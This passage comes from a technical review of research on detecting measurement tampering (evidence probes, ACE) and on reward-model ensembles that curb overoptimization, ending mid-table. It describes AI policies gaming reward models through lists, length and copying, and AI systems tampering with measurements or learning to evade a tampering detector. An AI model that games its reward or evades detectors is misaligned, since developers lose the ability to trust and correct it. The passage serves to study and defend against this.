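over the trusted set and the inconsistent part of the untrusted set. It ignores untrusted examples whose measurements agree, since nobody knows which of those are fakes. The probe then scores the positives, on the assumption that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model. The disagreement here is between measurements, not between models.

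On diamonds, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how good this is. In their results section, they report that every technique fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary table they rate four techniques as close to it. On stories and text properties, the probe beat the simple baselines but fell far short of the probe trained on true labels. On function correctness, it did worse than the simplest baselines, although even training on the true labels gave poor results there.

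A plausible cause of the failures on the last two datasets is that incorrect functions often pass one test and fail another without any tampering, so inconsistent measurements aren't evidence of tampering there. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post that accompanied the datasets, predicts that the probe will be useful but calls it "not a robust technique".

Roger and colleagues set a threshold for diamonds without labels by modelling the probe's scores on positive examples as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the threshold let through 3.8%.

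### How ACE selects where to disagree

Unlike the evidence probe, the method proposed in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need cases of failed tampering. ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, is named after a task that Armstrong's group had set out earlier. Like DivDis, it trains several heads on a shared network, but it makes them differ on only some of the unlabelled inputs.

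With two heads and two classes, each training step works as follows:

1. For every unlabelled input in the batch, compute p₁(0) p₂(1), the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1, and also p₁(1) p₂(0), the probability of the reverse.
2. Take the k inputs with the highest value of the first product and the k with the highest value of the second.
3. Treat those disagreements as correct labels and train both heads towards them.
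4. Ignore the other unlabelled inputs.

The loss on the unlabelled data is

(1/k) Σ [−ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ [−ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0)],

where each sum runs over its own k inputs. ACE adds this, with a weight that the developer sets, to the ordinary loss on the labelled data. This is self-training, because the model's own guesses become its training labels.

The number k depends on an assumed rate of disagreement, r, which is a lower bound on the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two concepts differ. ACE splits this rate equally between the two directions of disagreement, so k is rN/2, rounded down, for a batch of N inputs. In a batch of 64, a rate of 0.1 gives 3 inputs in each direction and a rate of 0.5 gives 16. If one direction is much more common than the other, ACE can instead rank all possible disagreements together and take the most probable ones.

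Suppose the first head gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 on some input and the second gives it 0.4. The heads barely differ, but p₁(1) p₂(0) is 0.36, which may put the input among the top k. If it does, its loss is −2 ln 0.6, or about 1.02. Training that moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers this loss to 0.21. An input on which both heads give label 1 a probability of 0.99 ranks near the bottom and adds nothing to the loss.

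D-BAT would give the second input a loss of 3.9. Benoit and colleagues point out that this loss grows without limit as two members become confident of the same answer. If its assumed rate is low enough, ACE does not push the heads to disagree where two features such as colour and shape agree, so it gives a head that has correctly learned shape no incentive to answer wrongly there.

Daniels and colleagues prove a version of this for two heads. The true pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible ACE loss whenever the assumed rate for each direction of disagreement is no higher than the actual rate. For D-BAT and DivDis, this holds only at the rates Benoit and colleagues had already identified, which are 100% for D-BAT and, with balanced classes, 50% for DivDis. The proof shows that ACE doesn't penalise the true pair, but wrong pairs can have an equally low loss, and Daniels and colleagues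 note that ordinary training trivially has the same property. For example, if the concepts differ on half the inputs and r is 0.1, two heads can satisfy ACE by differing confidently on a tenth of the inputs and agreeing on the rest.

Training towards definite labels also makes the heads confident, which moves their decision boundaries into regions with few inputs. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions, which would make confident heads more likely to learn separate concepts than mixtures of them.

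Self-training, in which a model learns from its own guesses, can also amplify mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested other methods that use self-training and found them vulnerable to false correlations, which can produce wrong labels whose errors then spread during training. ACE faces a similar risk if the heads' first small differences are unrelated to the intended concept. It reduces this risk by starting with an assumed rate of zero and raising it each epoch, so that it trains on the most probable disagreements first.

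### Choosing a model and a rate without labels

Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues used some labels from the target data to choose between training runs. Daniels and colleagues instead compute the whole ACE loss on held-out data, both labelled and unlabelled, and keep the run with the lowest total. Across five datasets, this total predicted ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly, while a lower loss on the labelled part alone tended to go with lower accuracy.

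The total loss can also help set the rate. If the assumed rate is below the actual one, ACE can find enough real disagreements and the loss stays low. If it is above the actual one, ACE forces disagreement on inputs where the concepts agree, and the loss rises. The developer therefore trains with a range of rates and picks the highest one before the loss gets much worse. This gave a very strong signal on two synthetic image datasets and a moderate one on two realistic datasets. But Daniels and colleagues used the actual rates and test results to choose the cut-off for "much worse", and the search takes many training runs.

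None of this identifies which head learned the intended concept. In the image and sentence benchmarks, Daniels and colleagues used true test labels to match heads to concepts. Using ACE on a new problem of that kind would still require a few labels.

### Results on false correlations

They tested ACE on six datasets in which two concepts coincided throughout the training data. These included Waterbirds, MNLI, and photographs of faces in which all the women were blond and all the men dark-haired. They used a ResNet for most of the images and BERT for the sentences, both small by the standards of language models. They varied the mixture of unlabelled inputs so that the concepts differed on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those inputs.

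When ACE assumed a rate of 10%, it was the best method at an actual rate of 10%, and its accuracy fell as the actual rate rose. When it assumed a rate of 50%, it was the best method at actual rates of 50% and above but did badly below that. DivDis reached its own highest accuracy at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, which is consistent with the proofs. ACE therefore lets the developer set the assumption about the unlabelled data, but the setting still has to be roughly right.

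They also used the original Waterbirds data, where a few training images break the correlation between bird and background. The table gives accuracies when both heads learned from the bird labels.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
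| ACE, assumed rate 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assumed rate 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

In the worst group, the better ACE setting beat DivDis by a margin within the variation between runs, which was 8.1 percentage points for DivDis. Its lead on background was much larger. One ACE head learned to recognise birds and the other learned to recognise backgrounds, whereas the second DivDis head seems to have learned a mixture. With an assumed rate of 0.1, ACE was hardly better than ordinary training in the worst group.

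D-BAT improved from 60.2% to 89.6% on birds when its first network was trained on true background labels. The second network can learn about birds by disagreeing with the first only if the first has learned something clearly different. Ordinary training on this data instead teaches the first network a mix of birds and backgrounds.

### Results on tampering

Daniels and colleagues then tried ACE on two of the four tampering datasets, using the 350-million-parameter Codegen model for diamonds and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for stories. They took labels from the trusted examples and used the untrusted ones as unlabelled inputs. One head was meant to learn the outcome, and the other whether all the measurements were positive.

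Tampering makes the task easier in one respect, because measurements can look good when the outcome is bad, but the reverse rarely happens. ACE therefore uses only the half of its loss that trains the outcome head to answer "bad" where the heads disagree. This also means no labels are needed to choose which head to use.

| Method | Diamonds | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
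| ACE, assumed rate 0.1 | within 0.01 of the probe | below the probe, well above the simple baselines |
| DivDis | below ACE, above the simple baselines | further below ACE, above the simple baselines |

These scores are AUROCs averaged over eight runs. The probe scores higher than the 0.95 and 0.86 that Daniels and colleagues attribute to the original study. They suspect small differences in the underlying measurement predictor and warn against comparing the two studies directly.

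They describe ACE as competitive without access to the untrusted measurements, whereas the evidence probe has to know which measurements are inconsistent. For diamonds this is fair, with two qualifications. First, the assumed rate of 0.1 almost exactly matched the share of fakes among the untrusted examples, about 10%, which a developer facing real tampering wouldn't know. Second, their appendix describes training a predictor on the measurements first, as Roger and colleagues did. If they put the ACE heads on top of that predictor, the untrusted measurements had already influenced the features available to the heads.

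Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against a system too sophisticated to leave traces of failed tampering. With such a system, the evidence probe would have no inconsistent examples to learn from. Their experiment doesn't test this case, because ACE's unlabelled inputs still included the failed attempts, although they weren't marked as such.

They acknowledge that ACE is sensitive to the assumed rate and that disagreement alone doesn't always lead to the intended concept, because heads can differ over an unrelated feature and still fit the labels. This is especially risky with tampering data, where every untrusted example is harder than the trusted ones. The heads could learn to disagree about difficulty, even on examples where the outcome and the measurements match.

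### What the detectors may have learned

A high score on the diamond dataset doesn't show that a detector tracks where the diamond is. The evidence probe has the best score, but its training gives trusted programs the same label whether they keep or lose the diamond, so at most it learns to recognise tampering.

The outcome head in ACE has to fit the trusted labels, but it could do so with the rule "the measurements are positive and nothing looks tampered with". This rule and "the diamond is in the vault" give different answers for programs that keep the diamond but also contain a decoy or an overwritten measurement. Roger and colleagues removed programs from the test set if the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it, because a diamond detector and a tampering detector can both remove the incentive to tamper. As a result, the benchmark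 can't distinguish between the two. The removed programs made up half of the generated data and stayed in the training set, so ACE could have learned to treat many of them as tampering without lowering its test score.

Simpler detectors also did surprisingly well. Roger and colleagues trained one probe to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, both real and fake, because they guessed that the fakes would look stranger. It scored 0.91 on diamonds. Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, was meant to isolate the model's internal representation of the diamond. It scored 0.89, but a version without the part meant to do this scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues concluded that their explanation for its success was probably wrong.

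Their detectors worked about equally well on action templates missing from their training data, so they had not just memorised particular tricks. They also worked about as well after Python's keywords and symbols were replaced with arbitrary letters. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns in the dataset rather than using what they already knew about code. They didn't run these checks on ACE, which came later but used the same dataset and the same small model. Scoring ACE on the removed programs would be a more direct test. The stories give somewhat better evidence of whether a detector has learned about the outcome, because they include crimes that really do earn the money. ACE did worse than the evidence probe there.

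A tampering detector would be enough for some purposes. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post about the same research, proposes lowering an AI system's reward whenever a detector finds tampering and having people judge the rest from untampered measurements. Commenters objected that this also trains the system to evade the detector, and that a capable enough system would learn to do so instead of giving up tampering. The reply was that tampering should remain distinct inside the model, where a detector that reads activations can find it. According to the post, nobody has a definition precise enough to say whether a given dataset has the structure that these techniques need. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* doubted that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. The datasets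 can't show whether a system would learn to evade a detector, because the fakes in them were fixed before anyone trained one.

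## How an ensemble of reward models curbs overoptimization

Unlike those fixed fakes, a policy changes in response to its reward model. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both search for high-scoring responses, and some responses score highly only because the reward model overrates them. An ensemble can reduce the damage. The developer trains k reward models on the same human comparisons, puts their scores on one scale, combines each response's k scores into one, and optimises the policy against that combined score. If one member overrates a bad response and the others don't, the combined score is lower than that member's own.

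The members of such an ensemble usually differ only in their random seeds. Unlike DivDis and ACE, this method doesn't train its members to disagree. It also uses their disagreement differently, to lower the reward during optimisation without anyone having to look at the response.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so each reward model in an ensemble can end up with a different constant C(x) added to all its scores for prompt x.

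If each reward model in an ensemble adds its own constant offset to all its scores on a prompt, the ranking of responses by mean score stays the same, because the average offset shifts every response equally. The offsets can change the ranking by minimum score, however. Suppose two members give response P a score of 2 and response Q a score of 0, while a third gives P 1 and Q 1.5. The minimum is 1 for P and 0 for Q, so P wins. If the third member has an offset of −10 on this prompt, its scores become −9 and −8.5. These are the minimum for both responses, so Q wins even though two of the three members score P higher. The median fails in a similar way. If the first two members have offsets of +10 and −10 and the third has none, the third member's scores are the median for both responses, and Q wins again. A penalty on the spread of scores fails too, because the spread then includes differences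 in offset as well as disagreement about the responses.

The penalty with which Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point is the second term of the training loss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, each member minimises

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²,

with η = 0.01 in their experiments on preference data. Scores of 7 and 5 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of 1 and −1, but they add 0.01 × 144 = 1.44 to the loss, while 1 and −1 add nothing. On new prompts, the members share a zero point only as far as this centring generalises. Models that learn from labels on single texts, such as "factual" or "not factual", have no free offset and need no such term.

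### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules. One takes the mean of the members' scores. Another, worst-case optimization, takes the minimum. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes

mean − w × variance,

where the developer sets the weight w. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

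The table applies these rules to three invented responses, A, B and C, with a weight of 0.5 on the variance. Response C is bad, but all five members give it high scores.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | −1.52 | −0.40 |
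| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks B above A because one ensemble member gives B a very high score. All the other rules rank A above B. Every rule ranks C first because the members agree on its score.

Even the mean improves on the fifth member alone, because it cuts B's lead over A from six points to 0.4. If the members' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the error of a five-member average has a standard deviation of 0.45. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a proxy is close enough to the true reward, on average over the base model's responses, the gain from optimising the proxy carries over to the true reward. It also derives how fast the average of an ensemble converges.

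The minimum has no weight to tune, but a low score from a single member can be enough to reject a good response. The variance penalty uses every member's score, but it can produce a result lower than any of them. It gives B −1.52, although the lowest member's score is 1. The effect of the weight w also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the same w penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean.

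### A test with simulated human judges

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Theirs had 7 billion parameters. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. In half of the experiment, they flipped 25% of these choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxy reward models on the labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same data, and they differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

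The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4. Producing and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher. Optimizing the ensemble's minimum score or its variance-penalized score led to no overoptimization in this range, but optimizing its mean score did when the labels were noisy.

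A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where the scale's zero is set, so the win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices higher than a single model's about 58% of the time. With larger reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, this rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. When they extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' results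 stayed stable.

They also measured how the members' disagreement changed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among them increased by about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean. The policy was evidently moving towards responses like B, which some members overrated. A variance penalty with a weight of only 0.1 limited the increase to about 20%.

Ordinary validation would not have identified the reward models prone to overoptimization. The single model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. The value of w mattered little within a reasonable range. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble noticeably improved results, and a fifth usually added little.

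The sample answers are less impressive than the scores. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Policies trained with the minimum or the variance penalty gave shorter, less repetitive answers, which Coste and colleagues call strong, but the one trained with the variance penalty wrongly put Seattle's airport about 70 miles east of the city.

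### Separate pretraining runs

The five members in that experiment shared a pretrained model, which may limit how much they can differ. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to error, and attributed this partly to all the members coming from a single language model.

To test the effect of pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google text model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. A finetune ensemble contains five reward models from the same pretraining run, while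 a pretrain ensemble contains one from each of the five runs.

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors. On all three, the 25 models in each grid were about equally accurate on held-out examples.

The differences between reward models appeared under optimisation. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those choices 2.63, and models from other runs scored them 2.35. Two models from the same run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. Models from the same pretraining run therefore share part of the selecting model's overestimate, and an ensemble whose members differ only in finetuning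 can't detect that part.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger T5 reward model to judge the quality of summaries. The win rates below are the share of posts for which this judge scored the best-of-64 summary above one from the initial policy. Both kinds of ensemble averaged their reward models' scores.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
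| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Pretrain ensembles did best at every model size, but a larger single model was at least as good a use of parameters. Five models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) reached 85.0%, about the same as one model with 3 billion. The smallest pretrain ensemble had 1.1 billion parameters across its five models and did clearly worse than a single model with 770 million.

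Ensembles helped more in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. The next table shows the judge's average score for Reddit summaries after training against reward models of 770 million parameters. The ensembles again use the mean of their members' scores. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further.

| KL weight | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
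|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Lowering the weight from 0.03 to 0.01 led to overoptimization with the single model and the finetune ensemble, and their results got worse. The pretrain ensemble kept improving and also beat a single reward model of 3 billion parameters, which reached 1.73. With reward models of 220 million parameters, however, the pretrain ensemble overoptimized too, and its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82.

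The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it might share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, to compare pairs of responses. PaLM 2 also preferred responses obtained with ensembles to those obtained with single reward models. In best-of-n, by its judgments, pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries, but not on assistant answers. Its judgments also showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did.

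### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n and, with a small KL penalty, in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking (high reward for behaviour that the developer wouldn't endorse) but don't eliminate it. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because both found that ensembles beat single reward models, and Coste and colleagues also saw some overoptimization in PPO without the KL penalty.

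The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used a gold model's choices and flipped some at random. Random flips favour long answers as often as short ones, so they don't give all five members the same bias. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their assistant and Reddit reward models on human choices, which can contain consistent biases that every member can learn.

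The results also depend on the evaluation method. Coste and colleagues used the same model to produce the labels and judge the results, so anything it overrated counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues added a second judge. They also inspected the policies' outputs and found habits, such as answering in lists, that every member of the ensemble rewarded. They trained a separate policy to rough convergence for each KL weight, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked reward and divergence over a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses available at that divergence.

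The studies also differ on which rule works best. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues avoided overoptimization only with the minimum or the variance penalty, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean performed best or nearly best in most tests. Model size may explain the difference. The cautious rules slightly outperformed the mean for the smallest T5 models on Reddit summaries, which Eisenstein and colleagues attribute to greater variance. Coste and colleagues' main reward models were a fifth of that size, and the flipped labels added more variance. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are the better guide for developers who use large reward models and human labels.

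### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. Fu and Xue (2026) measured the increase in *UMM-RM* for reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. Training took about one hour for a single model and four hours for an ensemble of four. Scoring a batch of responses took 382 milliseconds with the single model and 1,544 with the ensemble. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for others to use.

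Low-rank adapters reduce the memory and training an ensemble needs. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, the correction contains about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The ensemble members share the pretrained weights, so each needs only its own set of adapters. Scoring is still slow because the response must pass through the network once for each member.

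Several output heads on one shared network are faster than separate reward models because the network runs only once per input, but the heads share its features and may end up with similar weights. Fu and Xue cite a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such methods produce only finetune ensembles, whose members all share one pretraining run.

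Weight averaging turns the ensemble into a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model. According to *WARM*, this works because fine-tuned models with the same pretraining are linearly mode connected, meaning the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model had a 79.4% win rate against one trained with a single reward model.

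Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee this connection, since the BERT runs shared it and still ended up in separate basins. Weight averaging also discards the disagreement, because it gives the developer one score per response, with no spread to penalise or use as a warning.

Fu and Xue's own method also ends with one ordinary model. It uses a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several alternative sublayers, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The training steps are as follows:

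1. Copy each of the chosen layers into eight experts. One is always active and has a weight of 0.75, and the router chooses two, four or six of the other seven.
2. Train this enlarged model on the preference data.
3. Merge the eight experts into one layer by a weighted average. The always-active expert keeps its weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets the weights of the others.

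The merged model took about two hours to train and scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model. In PPO training, the policy's gold score still peaked and then fell, but it ended well above the score reached with an ordinary reward model. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the policy trained with the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble's policy, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

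These are small margins over weak baselines. On one of the test sets, the ordinary reward model picked the human-preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is below chance, and the best merged model reached 57.6%. The result also depended on the weight of the always-active expert, as the policy overoptimized when that weight was 0.1 instead of 0.75.

A single model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each reward from a few non-negative hidden factors and learn a probability distribution over the factors instead of fixed values. They report substantially less overoptimization than with strong baselines. However, the uncertainty still comes from one pretrained network, as it does in an ensemble of heads.

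### Different base models

Ensemble members could differ more if they were built on language models from different developers, which differ in training data as well as seeds. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of base model can matter in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which let them rank all possible one-token answers without sampling.

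In earlier work, members of the same group had found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The new study tested this pattern on 54 prompts, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success and skills) or communion (such as friends and relationships). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

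Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but did not close the gap between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. Two existing models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though their training method deliberately preserves part of the base model.

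An ensemble of five Llama-based models would show little of this problem, since all five would tend to favour freedom over love. Adding Gemma-based models would show that the comparisons don't settle which answer is better. It is less clear what the policy should do about this, because a variance penalty would lower the scores of both answers and favour a third on which the members happen to agree, which might not be better. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, although the earlier work found similar patterns in responses of up to nine tokens.

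Using different base models in an ensemble doesn't guarantee protection against overoptimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. The judges were the Qwen model being trained and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". The reward was smoother than with one judge, and the policy's accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The result may not carry over to separately trained reward models, because these judges were general language models and one of them was the policy itself.

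### One formula for the combination rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty began as heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula. The paper replaces a response's single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability.

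They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay for the change. The payment is β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward of the response is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

min over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over p. For response B and β = 1, the adversary moves almost all the probability from the score of 8 to the scores of 1. The average reward under Q is then about 1.00 and the payment about 0.22, so the effective reward is 1.22.

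If β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, changes are almost free, and it gives the minimum. In between, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

mean − variance/(2β) + further terms.

The further terms vanish when p is a normal distribution (a bell curve). The variance penalty is then exact, with w = 1/(2β). The scores of B are nothing like a bell curve, so for B the formula and the penalty can differ greatly:

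| β | Effective reward of B | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −36.8 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −1.52 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.01 |

The effective reward always lies between the lowest score and the mean, but a variance penalty can push the reward arbitrarily far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a value below the minimum. They still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because the terms beyond the variance are hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

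Hahami and colleagues' proposal for choosing w is less convincing. They suggest using the weight of the KL penalty on the policy as β, so that the developer has one fewer setting to tune. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, that weight was typically 0.01, which would make w equal to 50, but the values of w that worked were 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL weight need not be equal, and suggest that a freely chosen w may compensate for badly calibrated reward models. They also take the success of the variance penalty as a sign that the scores in real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak. But success with weights so far from the predicted one is weak evidence for that, since many rules that penalise disagreement might have worked.

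Caution is an assumption built into the formula. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty instead gives +β ln E[e^(r/β)], which raises a response's effective reward when the reward models disagree about it. With β = 1, B rises to 6.39, well above both A and C. The minus sign in the cautious formula comes from assuming an adversary, which is reasonable when optimization pushes the policy toward the reward model's mistakes. The adversary makes no difference to response C because all five of its scores are 3. There is no lower score to move probability to, so the effective reward is 3 for every β.

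## Errors that all reward models in an ensemble share

In the invented example above, every combination rule put the bad response C first because all five members had given it a score of 3. Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of this. They read the outputs of policies trained with reinforcement learning and picked out five features that had become far more or less common than in the initial policy's outputs or the preference data. They then tracked each feature in policies trained to maximize the mean score of a pretrain ensemble and in policies trained to maximize the score of each member alone.

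| Task | Feature | In the preference data | After training against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | Lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | Roughly 50% of answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | Preferred summaries copied slightly more | Longest copied sequence doubled |
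| News summaries | Length | No comparisons (labels on single texts) | Fell rapidly |
| News summaries | Numbers | No comparisons | Fell rapidly |

The ensemble couldn't discourage these habits because its members rewarded them. Policies trained against single members changed in the same ways, although only three came to write lists about half the time.

The preference data slightly favoured length and copying, and training pushed both far beyond anything in the data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour them, yet most ensemble members ended up rewarding them. On the factuality task, a short summary without numbers contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model learned to reward such summaries, which would explain why ensembles helped little on that task and why pretrain ensembles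 did no better there than finetune ensembles.

Their general explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models learn from short summaries that each extra word is worth 0.09, 0.095, 0.1, 0.105 or 0.11 points. For a summary 100 words longer than usual, they add between 9 and 11 points. The standard deviation is only 0.7, so subtracting it lowers the average bonus from 10 to just 9.3. Other ways of estimating uncertainty that ignore distance from the training data may fail in the same way.

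As this training changed the policy's responses, the members' rankings of them became less alike, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models from different pretraining runs. At the same time, the policy learned habits that all the members rewarded.

### Shared and individual error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab work out which errors averaging removes and which ones disagreement can detect. Suppose the members' scores are already on one scale. The score that member j gives a response is the response's true quality q plus an error. Split the error into a part c that all members share and a part uⱼ that belongs to member j:

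rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ.

Suppose also that these parts average zero over the policy's responses to a prompt and are independent of one another. The mean of J scores is then q + c + (average of the uⱼ), and the variance of its error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding members shrinks only the individual part.

Now measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. Subtracting the mean from rⱼ removes both q and c, so only the individual errors contribute. The expected disagreement is

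((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

If every member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the individual part (1 − ρ)σ². The variance of the mean's error is then σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. With independent errors it would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

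This formula comes from survey sampling, where ten answers from one household carry less information than ten from different households. For five members with σ² = 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Effective number | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
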